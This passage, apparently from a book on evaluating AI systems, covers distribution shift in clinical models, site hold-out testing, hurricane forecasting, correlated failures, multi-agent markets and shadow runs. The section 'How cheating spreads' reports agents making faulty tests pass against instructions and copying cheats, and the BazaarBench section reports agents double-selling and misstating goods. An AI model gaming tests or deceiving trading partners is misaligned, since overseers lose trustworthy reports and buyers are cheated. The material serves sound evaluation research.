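When only the inputs change, P(x) is different but P(y | x) is the same. For instance, a new camera takes darker photographs, or a clinic's patients are older. A photograph that shows disease still shows disease, but the system was trained on few photographs like it.

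When the illness becomes rarer or more common, P(y) changes, but sick people look as they did before, so P(x | y) stays the same. This happens when a hospital moves a detector from a specialist ward to general screening, where a given reading is less likely to mean illness. Evaluators can calculate how much less likely it is.

The hardest change to detect is a change in how a model's inputs relate to the outcome it predicts. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* examined sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, in nine services of one hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, did not distinguish septic patients from others in some services.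 A service with fewer patients will also produce fewer significant results, so the percentages may exaggerate the difference. But it makes sense that an abnormal reading is less informative in a ward where most patients have one.

Evaluators can detect a change in inputs without knowing anyone's diagnosis, for example by comparing the brightness of photographs at two sites. They have to count confirmed cases to measure a change in prevalence. A change in what a reading indicates takes the most work to detect, because evaluators need reliable diagnoses for patients with similar readings at both sites. Moving a system to a new site usually involves all three changes at once.

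### The same detector at two hospitals

A change in prevalence can ruin an alarm even if the detector works exactly as well as before. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it catches 80% of cases, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it stays silent for 90% of people without the condition. If p is the share of people who have the condition, the share of alarms that are right, known as the positive predictive value (PPV), is

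$$\text{PPV}=\frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p+0.1\,(1-p)}$$

| Per 1,000 patients | 20% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cases caught | 160 of 200 | 16 of 20 |
| False alarms | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Alarms that are right | 160 of 240 (67%) | 16 of 114 (14%) |
| All judgements that are right | 88.0% | 89.8% |

Staff at the first hospital see one false alarm for every two real ones. Staff at the second see about six false alarms for every real one, and will probably start ignoring the alarms. The detector's overall accuracy is still slightly higher at the second hospital, because nearly everyone there is well and the detector is usually right about people who are well.

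If nothing but the prevalence has changed, evaluators can predict the new figure before the detector arrives:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{p_{\text{new}}/(1-p_{\text{new}})}{p_{\text{old}}/(1-p_{\text{old}})}$$

At the first hospital, the odds that an alarm is right are 2 to 1, or 67%. Multiplying these odds by the fraction on the right, which is about 0.082, gives odds of 0.163 to 1 at the second hospital, or 14%. To reach 67% there with the same sensitivity, the detector would need a specificity of 99.2%. Raising the alarm threshold can increase specificity, but the detector would then miss more cases.

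### Holding out whole sites

Developers often pool the data from all their hospitals and keep a random fifth for testing. Every hospital then appears in both the training and test data, so the test measures performance on new patients from familiar hospitals.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. A specialist hospital and a general hospital each contribute 1,000 scans. At the specialist hospital, 80% of patients are ill, compared with 5% at the general hospital. A model learns only to tell the two hospitals' scanners apart, so it labels every scan from the specialist hospital "ill" and every scan from the general hospital "healthy". On a random split, it will be right about 87.5% of the time. At a third hospital with its own scanner, it has no basis for telling sick patients from healthy ones.

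To avoid this, evaluators set aside all the data from one or more sites before anyone trains a model. They use one of the remaining sites to choose settings, such as the alarm threshold, and train on the rest. They then run the finished system once on the sites they set aside and report the results for each site separately. If they have only a few sites, they can repeat the process, holding out a different site each time. They mustn't adjust the system after seeing the result, because they would then have used the held-out site's data to build it.

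*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that occur in practice, such as photographs from wildlife cameras in new places. One dataset contains microscope images of lymph node tissue from five Dutch hospitals, and the task is to detect whether an image contains a tumour. The researchers trained models on images from three hospitals, used a fourth to choose settings and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the fifth hospital, where guessing would give 50%. The tissue was the same kind, but hospitals stain and scan their slides differently.

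Koh and colleagues also tried training methods that other researchers had designed to withstand distribution shift, but large gaps remained. Researchers have since narrowed the gap on these slides by randomly varying the stain colours during training. This works because they know that stain colours differ between the hospitals, and it would not help with a difference nobody had noticed. Data from five hospitals in one country also can't show how a model would perform in another.

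### The Epic sepsis model

In 2021, Epic's sepsis warning model became the best-known failure of this kind when researchers at the University of Michigan tested it at their own hospital and found that it missed 67% of cases. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the model ranked patients. The AUROC is the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

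The move to a new hospital explains only part of the drop. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis used a different definition but wasn't wrong. The model had learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which is of little use to a hospital that wants to catch cases its clinicians miss.

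Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for external tests of the first version.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, using the scores it produced in real time. To compare the health systems, they chose for each one the alarm threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

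| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four systems. On the same visits, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of its alarms were right. Yet as of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version, while 95 were using the new one.

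The differences between hospitals are harder to deal with. Michigan's alarms were right only half as often as Emory's, even though sepsis was more common at Michigan, which should have made its alarms more reliable. The model was worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at Michigan. Wong and colleagues suggest that it is better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that develop during a long and complicated stay. About 39% of Michigan's sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% of Emory's.

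A hospital also can't copy another hospital's settings. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. All four systems had already tuned the model on their own patients, so these differences remained after tuning, and the study can't show how the model performs without it.

The 60% also leaves some patients out. The model is unreliable in the first hour if the hospital has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who already met the definition of sepsis by then without one. At Michigan, they made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as cases the model didn't catch, it caught

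$$0.60\times(1-0.301)\approx42\%$$

of Michigan's cases in advance. The same calculation gives 51% for Oregon, 54% for Emory and 48% for MetroHealth. Hospitals that are slow to run blood tests get less from the model, however well it reads the results.

Sepsis models can do well at new sites. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that researchers tested Sepsis Watch, a model developed by Duke University Hospital, on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* describes the model's performance across health systems as strong, but adds that such results remain uncommon.

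### What the next hospital can expect

A fifth hospital that is considering Epic's model wants to know how often the alarms will be correct there. The simplest approach is to pool the patients from all four health systems. The published percentages imply about 21,600 alarms, of which about 4,400 were correct. That gives 20.5%, with a margin of error of half a percentage point. Michigan's 13% is far outside that margin, which is so small because it treats the patients as if they all came from one hospital.

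A better method treats each site as one observation. In a random-effects meta-analysis, researchers give site i the weight

$$w_i=\frac{1}{v_i+\tau^2}$$

where v is the uncertainty from the limited number of patients at that site, and τ² is the variance between sites. If the sites barely differ, large ones dominate the average. If they differ a lot, a huge site counts for little more than a medium-sized one, because it still shows only how the system does in one place. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult treated its clinics in a similar way.

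In the Epic study, the sampling errors are tiny compared with the differences between hospitals, so the weights are almost equal and a simple average will do. Statisticians usually convert percentages to log-odds first, which keeps the results between 0% and 100%. The average is then −1.36, or 20%, and the standard deviation s between the k = 4 sites is 0.39. The range in which a new site should fall 95% of the time, called a prediction interval, is approximately

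$$-1.36\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}=-1.36\pm3.18\times0.39\times1.12$$

Here t is 3.18 because four sites give only a rough estimate of how much hospitals differ. Converted back to percentages, the range is 6% to 51%.

If 6% of alarms are real, staff would check about 16 false alarms for every real one, compared with about one if 51% are real. If the fifth hospital planned around the 20% average, it might need several times as many nurses as expected to handle the alarms. The wide range is a reason for it to run the model silently on its own patients before deciding whether to use it.

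More patients from the same four health systems would hardly narrow the range. If the study had covered 20 systems with the same spread, the range would be about 10% to 37%. The calculation also assumes that the next hospital resembles the ones in the study, which were all part of large US health systems. A small rural hospital, or one in another country, could easily fall outside the range.

### Eye screening in Thailand

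Comparing scores across sites will miss a problem that prevents the system from producing a result. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that were using a Google system to look for diabetic eye disease. The system had matched specialists in earlier tests on stored photographs. In the clinics, nurses took the photographs, often in rooms they couldn't darken, and the system rejected any that weren't clear enough to grade, which came to 21% of the 1,838 images it received in the first six months. Slow internet connections also delayed results that were supposed to be almost immediate.

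Both the inputs and the consequences of a bad photograph had changed. A human specialist can sometimes judge all or part of a blurred image, but when the system rejected an image, the nurse had to take another or send the patient to a specialist elsewhere.

Suppose the system catches 90% of the cases it grades, but can't grade 21% of patients. If nobody follows those patients up, it catches

$$0.79\times0.90\approx71\%$$

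of all cases. If the clinics refer every one of them, about 92% of cases get through to a specialist, but a fifth of all patients have to travel because of a bad photograph. An accuracy figure that leaves out ungraded images would be 90% either way.

The system's readings themselves were accurate. In a trial at nine Thai primary care sites that overlapped with the period of the nurses' difficulties, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that it detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, with a specificity of 95%. Fewer photographs might be rejected with better lighting or a more tolerant image filter, but someone has to observe the clinic first to see that these changes are needed.

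### Hurricanes that had not happened yet

Weather forecasting provides a clear success. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones predicts the path, strength and size of tropical storms up to 15 days ahead. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), the developers trained the model on data up to 2021, used 2022 to make all their design choices, and then kept the design unchanged. To test it on each year from 2023 to 2025, they retrained it on data up to the end of the previous year.

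Holding out whole years serves the same purpose as holding out whole hospitals. A random split could put a storm's position at noon in the training data and its position at six o'clock in the test data. The weather data the model needs arrive about six and a half hours late, so in the main comparisons the developers used forecasts that started six hours earlier and corrected them with the latest observations of the storm.

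For storms in 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day position forecasts were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based system, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and 335 km for an earlier AI model. The ECMWF system was that accurate only about 3.75 days ahead, so the new model gave about 30 hours more warning. A reviewer in the paper's published *Peer Review File* had asked whether patterns learned from the well-documented North Atlantic might cause errors elsewhere, but the results were consistent across oceans.

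The reviewer also objected that the scoring includes a storm only when every model predicted one, which favours cautious models that miss many storms but do well on the few they predict. Developers can also unintentionally learn about past storms by reading about them. Forecasts published before a storm happens avoid this second problem, and Google has been publishing them since June 2025. The reviewer had independently evaluated some of these and called live forecasts "significantly harder than standard ML evaluation", but still found the model better than existing ones at predicting storm strength.

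In the 2026 season up to September 6, the model's track forecasts beat the US National Hurricane Center's official ones by as much as 30% at five days, according to Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). It had also beaten them at most lead times in 2025. The 2026 season was unusual, with an intense El Niño and a record number of Pacific hurricanes, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). When Hurricane Isaias hit Florida in October, the main physics-based systems had predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Google's model, three days ahead, had predicted the time to within a few hours, according to Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026).

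The 30% applies to one lead time in part of one season. Forecasts for the same storm tend to be right or wrong together, so even hundreds of forecasts would amount to evidence from a few dozen storms at most. The model only matched the official forecasts on storm strength. ECMWF's own AI model predicted tracks well in 2025, but its forecasts of strength were worse than a guess from historical averages. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* attributes this to a coarse grid and a training method that smooths out the strongest winds. A correction cut the error to a third on 2025 storms, but it was tested after those storms had happened.

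The 30% also doesn't measure how much the model helps forecasters, because they already use it. As in the Oxford study of medical chatbots, people with access to a model did worse than the model alone, but here, Lowry explains, the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. Officials can't plan an evacuation around a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours. For Hurricane Lowell, Google's model had the smallest track errors, but at first its forecasts shifted far more than the official ones. To estimate the model's contribution, Alet and colleagues added it to the averages of several models that the Center uses as guidance. In this simulation, it reduced track errors by an average of 28% and errors in strength by 6%.

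Weather forecasting passes tests under new conditions more easily than a sepsis alarm or an eye-screening system, partly because a hurricane doesn't respond to the forecast and its path is known within days. A sepsis alarm can affect whether its own predictions are counted as correct. In the study of Epic's second version, patients counted as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics, and an alarm may prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which makes a large distortion of its score less likely.

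The inputs are also more stable than nurses' photographs, which a bright room can affect. The model receives the same global weather data wherever the storm is, and the physics is the same in the Pacific as in the Atlantic.

Track error also doesn't account for the people who use the forecast. A tool for nurses can help only if it works when nurses use it, and tests in real clinics include those nurses. A similar test of the hurricane model would measure whether an extra day's warning leads more people to leave in time. That depends on whether residents trust the warning, have a car, and have somewhere to go.

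## Testing many AI systems that share one environment

AI systems that pass their tests individually can still fail together. If every bank's system misreads the same applicant's records, she can't solve the problem by going to another bank. If ten shops' AI agents each book a lorry from the cheapest haulier for the same morning, and it has only three, seven deliveries fail even though each agent made a sensible choice. Agents that read one another's work can also copy bad practices from it. To find such failures, evaluators have to compare several systems' results for the same people, or let the systems interact.

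### People whom every system fails

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, make a table with a row for each person and a column for each available system. An entry F is 1 if the system fails that person and 0 if it doesn't. A row of nothing but 1s is a systemic failure. With N people and k systems, the rate of systemic failure is

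$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_{i1}\times F_{i2}\times\dots\times F_{ik}$$

Toups and colleagues compare S with the product of the systems' separate failure rates, which is the rate expected if the systems failed independently. They call this ecosystem-level analysis. It covers only part of ecosystem-level testing because it uses the systems' outputs but not people's responses to them.

Suppose three systems each fail 10% of people. If they failed independently, all three would fail the same person 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the table shows that this happens 4% of the time, that is forty times as often. When one system fails someone, the other two then both fail that person 40% of the time instead of 1%. Scoring each system separately would not detect this, because each one's failure rate is 10% in both cases.

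Toups and colleagues applied the method to an audit of commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The audit covered eleven datasets from 2020 to 2022, with three systems for each of three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands, and judging whether a text is positive or negative. On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

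| Dataset | Best system fails | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed | Share of the best system's failures that the others repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 53% |
| SHOP (text) | 7.8% | 0.09% | 3.9% | 50% |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 59% |
| RAFDB (faces) | 28.3% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 54% |

The observed rate is 43 times the independent one for SHOP and only 4 times for RAFDB, but the SHOP systems don't necessarily have more in common. The number of people all three systems fail can't exceed the number the best one fails, so the multiple for RAFDB couldn't have been higher than 7.5. The last column is easier to compare across datasets. It ranges from about 13% to 67% across the eleven and is around half for most of them.

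Improvements mostly helped people whom another system already served. When one system improved from one year to the next, 27% of the cases it could have fixed were systemic failures, meaning that both other systems also got them wrong, but only 10% of its improvement came from these. On one text dataset, Amazon's system corrected 78 systemic failures and created 78 new ones.

### Hard cases and shared blind spots

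Some of this overlap would occur even if the systems had nothing in common, because some cases are hard for any system. Suppose 20% of people have hard cases, such as a noisy recording, on which each system fails 40% of the time. On everyone else's cases, each fails 2.5% of the time. Each system still fails 10% overall, but all three fail

$$0.2\times0.4^3+0.8\times0.025^3\approx1.3\%$$

of people, thirteen times the rate under independence. For difficulty alone to produce the 4% in the earlier example, each system would have to fail about 63% of the time on some 16% of people, and never fail anyone else.

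Toups and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their data. For it to fit, about a quarter of the cases would have to be around 3.5 times as hard as the average, which they consider extreme. In one set of photographs, all three systems failed more often when people disagreed about the emotion shown, but they also failed on some pictures that people found easy. Toups and colleagues deliberately leave difficulty out of their baseline because a case can be hard for one kind of system and easy for another.

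Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show how much this choice matters in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. When they allowed for the difficulty of each question, the excess agreement among language models on two benchmarks shrank substantially, and in some cases became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that falls in a blind spot shared by all the models looks like a hard question. In another test on predicting people's incomes, a family of closely related models appeared to fail independently until they added other types of model for comparison.

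The number of people whom every system fails is the same whatever baseline is used, but the baseline matters when someone has to choose a remedy. A better microphone may help if the recordings are hard to understand, while a system trained on other voices may help if the existing systems share a weakness.

People share failures too. On 656 images of skin conditions, two dermatologists' mistakes overlapped more than those of two AI models. However, the models' overlap varied with skin tone. Both models failed on the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than independence predicts for the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often for the lightest. The dermatologists' overlap did not differ significantly by skin tone. A second AI opinion may therefore be less useful to a patient with dark skin, although two models and 656 images are limited evidence.

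### Language models that make the same mistakes

A company that replaces one language model with another, or asks several and takes a vote, benefits only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong options would match a third of the time, although some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More accurate models agreed more in their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

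Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with real CVs. Twenty firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were random, an applicant would have a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of getting no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% isn't a rate of wrongful rejection.

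The result also depends on counting interviews, whereas an evaluator worried about unemployment should count jobs. In a second simulation, 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants, so 30 people went without a job however the firms ranked them. Those who were hired got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the applicants it favoured received more offers and could choose. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk that some people are shut out entirely.

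Comparing models two at a time can also miss systemic failures. Suppose three systems each fail 10 of 100 people, and every pair has 4 failures in common. All three systems may fail the same 4 people, or each pair may share a different 4, in which case every person has at least one system that works for them.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%), while the correlations between pairs of models had predicted only 2.1%. Therefore, no method of choosing among these models' answers could score above 94.8% on those 330 problems. Some of the 17 failures may not reflect a shared weakness, because a wrong answer key or an overly strict grading program would also make every model fail. Multiple-choice questions can hide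 shared weaknesses, because at least one of 67 models will usually guess right. When Chen asked a set of science questions without answer options, all the models failed the same 12.7% of them.

For numerical forecasts, the design-effect formula from the Kenyan clinic trial shows how little a second or third model can add. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model. If their errors are of similar size, averaging the three is worth as much as

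$$\frac{3}{1+(3-1)\times0.77}\approx1.2$$

independent forecasters. For people, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three forecasters worth 1.9 to 2.5. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, since an upset in an election surprises every sensible forecaster in the same direction.

### Agents that trade with one another

Evaluators can find shared mistakes by putting separate test results side by side. To see how agents react to one another, they have to run them together. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an AI agent. A customer's agent might look for a certain dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searches a directory, questions the restaurants' agents, receives offers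 and pays. The benefit to the customer is

$$U=V\times F-P$$

V is the order's value to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price. F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and P is the price paid. If the dish costs $10 on average, a suitable meal for $9 gives a benefit of $11. The same meal gives a loss of $9 if the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating the customer required. The researchers added up these benefits and compared the total with the highest possible total.

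When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. Returning more matches made the results worse. In the restaurant market, going from 3 search results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

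All the models also favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. This doesn't harm a customer if the offers are equally good. But if every customer's agent behaves this way, a restaurant can gain more from answering quickly than from cooking better or charging less. The experiment doesn't show whether restaurants would start to prioritise speed, because its agents didn't learn from earlier sales.

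Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) let markets develop for longer in *BazaarBench*. In each of three markets, 100 agents running one model bought and sold second-hand goods for 30 simulated days. The researchers then copied each market several times, put a model they wanted to test in charge of 20 of the agents, and ran every copy for another week. In some copies, the agents kept their ordinary instructions, which included telling the truth about the goods. In others, the 20 agents also had sales targets with deadlines, or instructions to exploit other traders. The simulator recorded each item's owner and original condition, so the researchers could check sellers' claims.

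Even with ordinary instructions, all five tested models tried to promise one item to several buyers. Deadlines raised the number of attempts from 71 to 107. A test with a single buyer can't detect this fault, because each conversation can look honest by itself.

Much of the trouble did not show up in the platform's own statistics. When the tested agents had instructions to exploit others, the platform recorded 33.4% of their sales as complete even though the item was unavailable or its condition was overstated, up from 15.4%. Yet the overall completion rate fell only from 86% to 83%. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33, mostly from goods the sellers had never owned.

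But the gain depended on the market's rules. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earnings assuming that buyers who inspected an item would refuse it if something was wrong, exploiting others raised earnings only from $17.65 to $18.18. The platform also didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, and a marketplace that did could prevent much of the double selling.

A simulated freight market supports the same conclusion. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) reports that the agents started with an extreme consensus, but whether it lasted depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded. The paper also describes experiments in which language models kept making similar choices even when a game rewarded them for differing, whereas people's choices varied more. Agents like these would be prone to the haulier problem, and a price that rises with demand might be enough to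 make them choose differently.

### How cheating spreads

Agents that work as a team can read one another's solutions, including dishonest ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each session as one agent. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording the design and analysis before running them. About 80% of the agents used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

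Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents came up with these cheats themselves, so some of the difference could be because some problems were easier to cheat on. Vaid ruled this out as the main cause by planting cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

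A fault that looks rare in a test of single agents can therefore become common in a team. If each agent has an independent 7% chance of cheating without any example to copy, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

$$1-0.93^{16}\approx69\%$$

and the others can then learn from it. The wording of the task matters too. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepted code which passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated.

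Catching the cheat only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated as well. One likely reason is that even rejected code showed them how to pass a test that honest code couldn't. A warning from an honest agent worked better if it came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% when the record showed it had been accepted.

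Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and none of it was labelled. Each network included one planted agent that always cheated. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On the other problem, which accounts for a third of the sessions, no agent copied the planted cheat.

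The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this ranking of companies may not hold elsewhere.

Cheating can also start and spread without a planted cheater. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that worked on mathematical proofs and found fraudulent ones in a shared library while looking for good techniques. The technology site tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents objected to the fakes or checked them, but had no way to stop them. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an evaluation had communicated, although the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*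 cautions that these agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

### Simulated societies and real ones

These simulations often run hundreds of agents on one model. The work on simulated users showed that giving agents different names and goals doesn't make them as varied as people. A real market will contain agents from several companies. In a mixed team, a few agents that report faults might stop a cheat early, or the others might ignore them once the system had accepted the cheat. Vaid's results make both outcomes plausible, and evaluators can test which one occurs by varying the mix of agents.

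The number of agents also overstates the amount of evidence. Agents in one network affect each other, the same interference that complicates field experiments, so Vaid's 12 networks are closer to 12 observations than to thousands. Wang and colleagues ran each of their 45 combinations of market, model and instructions once. *Market-Bench* (2026) reports that a few of its 20 competing agents accumulated most of the money, but it used a single market configuration with six time steps. Chance events early in a run can determine which agents get rich, and measuring how often that happens requires repeated runs.

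A simulation can also misrepresent a market because its traders are less competent than real ones. In Pan, Lian and colleagues' *Business Arena* (2026), where an agent runs a cross-border shop, even the best model did substantially worse than strategies designed by people. A market full of such agents might leave bargains unclaimed that experienced traders would take within minutes.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 employees, each with $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, and the employees then exchanged the items. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, only one of which was real. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic ran a pilot called Project Deal* (2026) reports that people with stronger models got better deals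 and that those with weaker ones didn't appear to notice. A satisfaction survey would therefore not have revealed the difference. But colleagues who see each other every day have little reason to sell things they don't own, so the project can't show whether BazaarBench's rates of bad sales are realistic.

Simulations are more convincing when they compare two rules in the same market than when they predict how often something will happen outside the simulation. Wang and colleagues' simulator could run the same week with and without a rule that reserves an item once a seller accepts an offer. If the rule nearly eliminated double selling, a real marketplace could introduce it for randomly chosen product categories and count how often two buyers pay for the same item.

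## Shadow runs, staged release and monitoring after release

A simulated marketplace can fail without anyone losing money, but a system eventually has to handle real cases. Developers can limit the harm by introducing it in steps. They usually begin with a shadow run, in which the system runs on real cases but nobody acts on its output. Then they release it to a few users, and later to more.

| Step | What evaluators record | Reasons to stop | What stays hidden |
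|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Missing inputs, late or failed results, errors | Errors or delays above a preset limit | How people respond to the output |
| Release to a few users | Complaints, ignored advice, results compared with non-users | A serious incident, or worse results than without the system | Rare harms and slow ones |
| Wider release | The same measures for each version and group of users | Any group's results fall below a preset limit | What would have happened without the system, once everyone has it |
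| Withdrawal | Whether results recover and people can manage without the system | The old way of working does more harm | Whether something else caused the problem |

### Running silently on live cases

Doctors who treat lung cancer need to know whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, because patients with the mutation need different drugs. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York first runs a rapid test, which takes about two days and uses up part of a tiny tissue sample. It then does full genetic sequencing, which takes over two weeks. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested EAGLE, an AI model that predicts whether the mutation is present from an image of the tissue.

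The researchers used past samples to choose two cut-offs for EAGLE's score. A score below the lower cut-off counts as negative and a score above the upper one as positive, and patients with either result can skip the rapid test. Samples in between still get the rapid test. The researchers then fixed the cut-offs and ran EAGLE silently on 197 new samples over four months in 2024.

EAGLE's results took a median of 44 minutes. With the loosest cut-offs, the hospital could have skipped 43% of the rapid tests, and 96.3% of negative results would have been right, compared with 95.4% for the rapid test alone in earlier samples. The 95% confidence interval for the 96.3% figure runs from 93.0% to 99.2%, so EAGLE could be slightly worse than the rapid test alone. The strictest cut-offs would have saved 18% of rapid tests, fewer than the 25% expected from past samples. The trial couldn't show whether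 pathologists would trust EAGLE enough to skip a test, because they never saw its output.

A shadow run also exposes faults outside the model. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software that three institutions have used to run EAGLE silently. The software logs when it found each slide, whether the analysis failed and when the result arrived. These records matter because a slide that never reaches the model gets no answer, like the photographs that the eye-screening system in Thailand rejected.

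Seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester used a shadow run to configure an AI system before switching it on. The system looks for 124 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays, and the trusts had to decide which ones should move an X-ray up the queue for possible lung cancer. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) compared three settings, using 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors and 1,282 from patients already known to have cancer.

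| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Known cancers flagged | Family doctors' X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

A group of clinicians settled on 32. Adding nine more would have caught about 14 more cancers in every 1,000, but would have put another 16 of every 100 X-rays in the priority queue, leaving less room to prioritise anything.

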